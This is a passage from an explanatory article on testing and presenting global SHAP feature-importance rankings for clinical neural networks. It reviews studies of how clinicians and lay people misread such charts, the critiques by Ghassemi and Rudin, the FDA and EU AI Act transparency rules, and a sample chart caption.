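Artificial data also tend to be simpler than hospital records. A more realistic test keeps real patients' features, with their correlations and rare values, and simulates only the outcomes from a formula with known weights. The investigator trains the same kind of network on the simulated outcomes and compares its ranking with the formula. She can also plant a shortcut by adding a column that matches the outcome in, for example, 90% of the training patients. If the network's accuracy falls sharply when she shuffles that column,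 a faithful ranking must place it near the top.

Removing features and retraining the network can test a ranking on real outcomes. The investigator removes the top-ranked features, trains a new network and measures how much worse it predicts, then repeats this with the same number of randomly chosen features. If the ranking is good, removing its top features should worsen predictions more. Sara Hooker and colleagues applied this test to image networks in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and found that several popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance.

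A network may fail on records with missing or averaged values only because it never saw such records in training. Retraining it on such records rules this out. But the retrained network can use substitutes for the removed feature, as with the duplicated laboratory value, so even a faithful ranking may fail this test. To avoid this, the investigator has to remove duplicates together, or change the feature without retraining the network, as Balfaqih and Arief did with their freight models.

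The two experiments are most useful together. If neither changing a feature nor retraining without it makes any difference, its high rank is probably an error of the explanation method.

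## Showing global importance to clinicians

A ranking can describe a network accurately and still mislead the doctor who reads it. Albumin ranked first for the sepsis network, and a doctor who sees it as the longest bar in a chart may draw conclusions that the chart doesn't support: that low albumin causes death from sepsis, that albumin decided her patient's result, that an albumin infusion would lower the risk, or that albumin would still rank first if someone retrained the network.

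Caironi and colleagues (2014), in *Albumin Replacement in Patients with Severe Sepsis or Septic Shock*, randomly assigned 1,818 patients to receive albumin with the usual fluids or the usual fluids alone. After 28 days, 31.8% of the albumin group and 32.0% of the other group had died. Low albumin is partly a sign of how ill a patient is, so a network can use it to predict death even if correcting it does not prevent deaths.

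Global importance also doesn't support the conclusion about the individual patient, because an average over thousands of other patients can't show whether albumin was decisive for her.

Researchers make such mistakes too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists false statements from published applied papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. In the two-feature model, a patient whose A is 2 has a SHAP value of 1 for A on the logit scale, but raising A by one unit adds only 0.5. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) describes how people wrongly take an attribution of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant or, if the feature is a protected characteristic, that the classifier is fair.

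The causal misreading may come partly from the form of the explanation. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) gives the example of an algorithm that rates a job seeker as likely to stay unemployed because she is over 55. The "because" correctly describes the algorithm, but a caseworker may take it to mean that age causes long-term unemployment.

### How often people misread explanations

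No study seems to have counted how often doctors make these mistakes with a global ranking. The closest evidence comes from lay people. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people in the UK to imagine a home health system that predicts the risk of a chronic disease. Half saw explanations of a logistic regression with seven features, and half of a decision tree. Each person saw four explanations, one of which was a bar chart of global importance.

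For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could check one against the bar chart, for example that glucose was the most important factor. They could not infer the other from the chart, for example that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars show the size of an effect but not its direction.

Participants understood the bar chart better than the model's own equation or tree, but they were also more likely to infer things from it that it did not show. Those who misread explanations were more confident than those who recognised their limits. The explanations described both models exactly, so the mistakes came from how participants read them. Doctors might do better because they know more about disease, or worse because they might fill in the direction of an effect from memory without noticing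 that the chart omits it.

*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested the causal misreading. In its first experiment, 93 people advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, from his education to whether he owned an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a low salary for Tom. A third also received explanations, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

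The third group was significantly more willing than the other two to recommend acting on the factors, for example by buying a plant. The prediction alone had no such effect. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations did not change how well people expected the factors to predict salary, so they seem to have affected causal beliefs specifically. In a second experiment, telling people that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, weakened the effect. Sentences of the form "if he had" invite a causal reading more strongly than a bar chart does, so a chart may have a smaller effect.

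Medical researchers with their own data also confuse prediction with causation. In *Prediction or causality?*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) reviewed 180 observational studies from leading journals in six fields. Of the 47 prediction studies, 14 interpreted their predictors causally, often by suggesting that patients change them. One paper about a dementia risk score concluded that a high BMI had protective effects. But none of the 30 studies from general medical journals mixed up the two aims.

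A disclaimer may not prevent a ranking from guiding treatment. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* warns that a high SHAP score for gait speed does not mean that walking faster would protect a patient from cognitive decline. Yet its ranking feeds a module that matches modifiable features, including gait speed, with existing recommendations. Exercise may well be good advice for these patients, but the ranking adds no evidence that it is. Users can also treat importance scores as a guide to action without being prompted. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, participants were likely to use the scores to choose which features to act on first.

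### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians often want to know which features influenced a prediction most, so that they can compare the model's reasoning with their own. *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* cites earlier research in which clinicians called such a list critical. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, one clinician approved of a SHAP chart because NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, was where the clinician would have ranked it. This comparison can reveal that a model uses features in a strange way, but it also leads clinicians to favor a chart that looks plausible over one that accurately describes the model.

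The same professionals strongly supported SHAP, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was and several found the axis labels unclear at first. They also asked for normal ranges on the chart, which is sensible because a doctor can interpret a lactate of 4 mmol/L much more easily than a SHAP value of 0.3. Intensive care clinicians had a similar preference in *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, which compared three displays for predicting which patients would need intubation. They found that the most useful display was a SHAP heat map that also showed trends over time.

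Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 American clinicians, 78% of them nurses, about four ways to explain a network that predicts death in hospital from admission notes. Fifteen preferred reasons written by a language model, and 12 preferred LIME, which highlighted words in the note. Nobody gave the top rank to highlights based on the network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's internal summary of the note. Several clinicians complained that these highlights marked words such as "of" and "with".

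The written reasons were the most popular but had the weakest connection to the network. GPT-4 wrote them from the note and the outcome label, without access to how the network had reached its prediction. The attention highlights came from inside the network, and the odd words they marked may partly reflect how it works. Hou and Wang had also removed examples with obvious errors, so their survey could not show whether any of the explanations helps a clinician notice a mistake.

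Clinicians can like an explanation without benefiting from it. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports that five clinicians gave its SHAP explanations average ratings of 3.6 to 4.6, but rightly does not treat their opinions as evidence of clinical benefit. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found no significant change in satisfaction, trust or understanding when health professionals received an explanation with a recommendation. Those with less expertise tended to find the tool more helpful even without an explanation.

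### What explanations add to a prediction

Experiments that measure decisions give better evidence than surveys. But most of them tested explanations of a single patient's result, often with image data, so they provide only indirect evidence about global rankings. A doctor can compare a heat map on a photograph with the patient's skin, but a global ranking gives her nothing to check against that patient.

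The largest recent study, on skin disease, is Xu, Hu and colleagues' *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Each participant saw 12 images and received one of four kinds of help: the AI's prediction and confidence alone, or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. A separate model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations to fit the AI's prediction, whether or not the prediction was right.

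The lay participants had to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. The AI was right about 10 of each person's 12 images. Its help raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but every kind of help made them worse when the AI was wrong:

| Help | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
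| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, but only because the AI was usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, the explanation would have no advantage over the prediction alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. When an explanation persuades people equally of good and bad advice, its benefit depends on how often the AI is right.

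The physicians had the harder task of typing in their top three diagnoses from a photograph. Without help, their first choice was right in 11.5% of cases. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT news article on the study, states that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. This is correct for the averages, but the 8.1-point difference had a p-value of 0.268 and a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. The study therefore gives no good evidence that written explanations improve physicians' accuracy, and only weak evidence that they reduce it.

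Written explanations seemed to help the physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without AI. This may matter even if a doctor's first diagnosis is no better, because a doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can ask for a second opinion.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resist wrong advice, because incorrect predictions hardly changed their accuracy. But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could have fallen by at most 11.5 points if these images were as hard as the others, whereas the lay participants started at about 70%. The study also labels people "deferential" if they were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time and receive the same label.

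This makes the findings about timing uncertain too. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share labelled deferential was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. With 153 physicians in eight groups, that is a difference of three or four people. The order made no significant difference to accuracy by the end of the experiment. This study does not establish that asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first prevents errors, although doing so is easy and sensible.

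The best evidence for showing clinicians detailed explanations comes from studies of specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when it was explained in terms that dermatologists use. The improvement was significant (p = 0.013), although only 34 of the dermatologists did better with explanations and 20 did worse. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations significantly raised confidence and trust, though higher trust is an improvement only if the AI's advice is reliable.

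*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports the clinical experiment most closely related to importance scores. In it, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about written cases, then decided again after receiving a recommendation. The recommendation was shown as results only, results with SHAP, or results with SHAP and a clinical explanation, with six cases for each format. Participants accepted the advice most when it included the clinical explanation. Their average agreement with "I would like to use this system frequently", on a five-point scale, was 2.97 for results only, 3.63 with SHAP and 4.08 with both SHAP and the clinical explanation.

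A sentence in clinical language can evidently spare doctors some of the work of interpreting a SHAP chart. But the experiment's main outcome was doctors' acceptance of the recommendations, so an explanation that made them accept every one, even the wrong ones, would get the highest score. The experiment therefore shows how to make advice more persuasive, but not whether patients would benefit.

### When the advice is wrong

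*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In the experiment, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays, and those for the biased models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

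| Help | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little or not at all, and they clearly did not undo most of the damage. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, which may be why many did not recognise the signs of bias in the heat maps.

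In an experiment with 257 medical students and 3,855 diagnoses, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that students shown explanations were 6.3 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. As with the lay participants in the skin study, explanations seem to have made the advice more convincing without doing much to help students tell whether it was correct.

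In a thesis at the University of Pavia, Orlowska compared clinicians' views of SHAP, a decision tree and a Bayesian network in cases where an AI recommended admitting or discharging patients with COVID-19. The clinicians followed the recommendation 86% of the time, but it was right in only 50% of cases. If both figures refer to the same cases, they followed at least 72% of the wrong recommendations, even if they followed every correct one.

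Clinicians may also be slow to learn from experience that an AI is wrong, a separate problem that can arise without any explanation of the model. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 223 physicians. An AI classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment, and the physicians decided whether to give it and could observe the results. The classification was useless in both experiments. The treatment worked moderately well in both groups of patients in the first experiment and in neither group in the second.

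The physicians trusted the classification in both experiments and did not use the results to correct it. In the second, they also did not realise the treatment was ineffective. Because the drug was invented, they couldn't question the advice using medical knowledge, as doctors normally would, so the experiments probably overstate the problem for familiar diseases. The experiments are more relevant to new biomarkers and risk scores, where doctors have little independent knowledge. A hospital can't assume that its staff will discover a faulty model by using it.

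### Who should see the ranking

Advocates of showing explanations to clinicians argue that doctors can recognise errors that developers miss. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, describes SHAP as valuable because it supports discussion of individual cases and lets a surgical team detect implausible model behaviour. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data is the strongest example, because a lung specialist would see at once that acting on it would be dangerous.

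However, the investigators in the pneumonia project had time to examine the whole model and could trace the pattern back to how hospitals treated asthma. A doctor with one patient and a few minutes is much less able to do this, and the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment mostly failed to discount the biased predictions. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP would not even show the doctor whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

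This is a reason to give global rankings to developers and auditors, who can shuffle a suspicious feature, retrain the network without it or check how nurses recorded it. A global ranking describes the whole model, so it is much more useful for deciding whether to deploy the model than for deciding how to treat one patient. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* argues instead that global rankings build trust by letting clinicians verify that a model's logic agrees with medical knowledge. Including clinicians in the audit, where someone can follow up their doubts, can meet both aims.

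Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that doctors cannot use present explanation methods to judge whether a particular prediction is right, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. A heat map may cover the correct part of a lung without showing whether the network responded to the disease there or to something else in the same place. Medicine already accepts treatments that nobody fully understands, such as paracetamol, because good evidence shows they work. Ghassemi and colleagues still consider explanations useful for finding faults and auditing models.

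The best reply is that validation data can have the same faults as the training data. The pneumonia models would have passed a test on past patients from any hospital that sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. A trial in which doctors use the model and researchers measure patient outcomes would be much more likely to expose such faults, but trials are slow, expensive and, if the fault is serious, risky for patients. Developers should therefore use importance scores to look for faults before the trial, and hospitals should use its results to decide whether to trust the model.

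Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would replace the network with an interpretable model. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a model, because if it were, it would be identical to the model and could replace it. She also argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. The later pneumonia study supports her, since its additive model predicted well and let doctors see and correct the curve for each feature.

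For tabular data, this is a strong argument for making developers show that a network beats a good interpretable model before they use the network. Simple models are not always as accurate, though. Baxt's nonlinear network made fewer than half as many errors as his linear one, and few people would expect a short list of rules to work well on raw X-rays. The study of left ventricular hypertrophy cites Rudin in support of its approach, although it explains its models with SHAP, the kind of post hoc explanation she wants to avoid.

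Clinicians can also mistake importance for causation when the model is interpretable. The bar charts that misled participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues came from a logistic regression and a small decision tree. A doctor can read every coefficient in a regression correctly and still conclude that changing a feature would help her patient. Participants were less likely to read too much into the model's equation or tree than into the bar chart, but they understood the equation or tree less well.

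### What the rules require

In the United States, federal law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026. It recommends a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the validation results. It does not require a feature ranking. A developer could include one, but a global ranking would not show the basis for a recommendation about one patient.

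In 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, whose guiding principles apply to networks that count as medical devices. The principles call for clear information about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They are not binding and do not prescribe feature importance or any other method of explanation.

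Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that hospitals and other organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The qualifier allows for systems that lack this ability. The article does not mention feature importance. A global ranking might help a hospital interpret a network, but it would not meet the article's requirements on its own.

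Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. Emergency patient triage is on that list, but diagnosis in general is not, so the article doesn't cover a network that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Where the right applies, the explanation must concern the decision about that person, which a global ranking does not describe.

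An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 13 will apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Its practical effect is less clear because it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which also seem to have been postponed.

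### A caption for a global ranking

No rule prescribes how to present a ranking, so its caption has to prevent as many misreadings as it can. A general warning against causal claims helps, but a specific one is better. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, warns that a high score for embryo quality or the woman's age does not show that changing it would change the chance of a live birth. Tešić and Hahn's second experiment suggests that a warning can weaken a causal misreading, but nobody seems to have tested a caption on doctors who read a global ranking.

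The following example describes an imaginary network with invented results:

> This chart shows the global importance of the four highest-ranked of 24 features in a neural network that predicts heart attack within 30 days in adults with chest pain. The network is a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer. Bars show mean absolute SHAP values on the logit scale for the network in use at this hospital. We computed them for 4,000 patients seen in 2025, none of whom we used for training, and filled in absent features from 1,000 randomly chosen training patients, without regard to each patient's other values. We also trained the network 50 times on the same patients with different random seeds. The 95% rank intervals for average importance over these runs, which hold for all features together, are 1 for troponin, 2 to 3 for age, 2 to 4 for creatinine and 3 to 4 for systolic blood pressure.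 In single runs, troponin always ranked first, while creatinine ranked anywhere from second to sixth. The intervals do not cover a new sample of training patients or another hospital, and where they overlap, the order of the features is uncertain. The bars do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, whether it causes heart attacks, whether treating it would lower a patient's risk, or whether it decided any particular patient's result. A feature with a low rank may still be decisive for a few patients.
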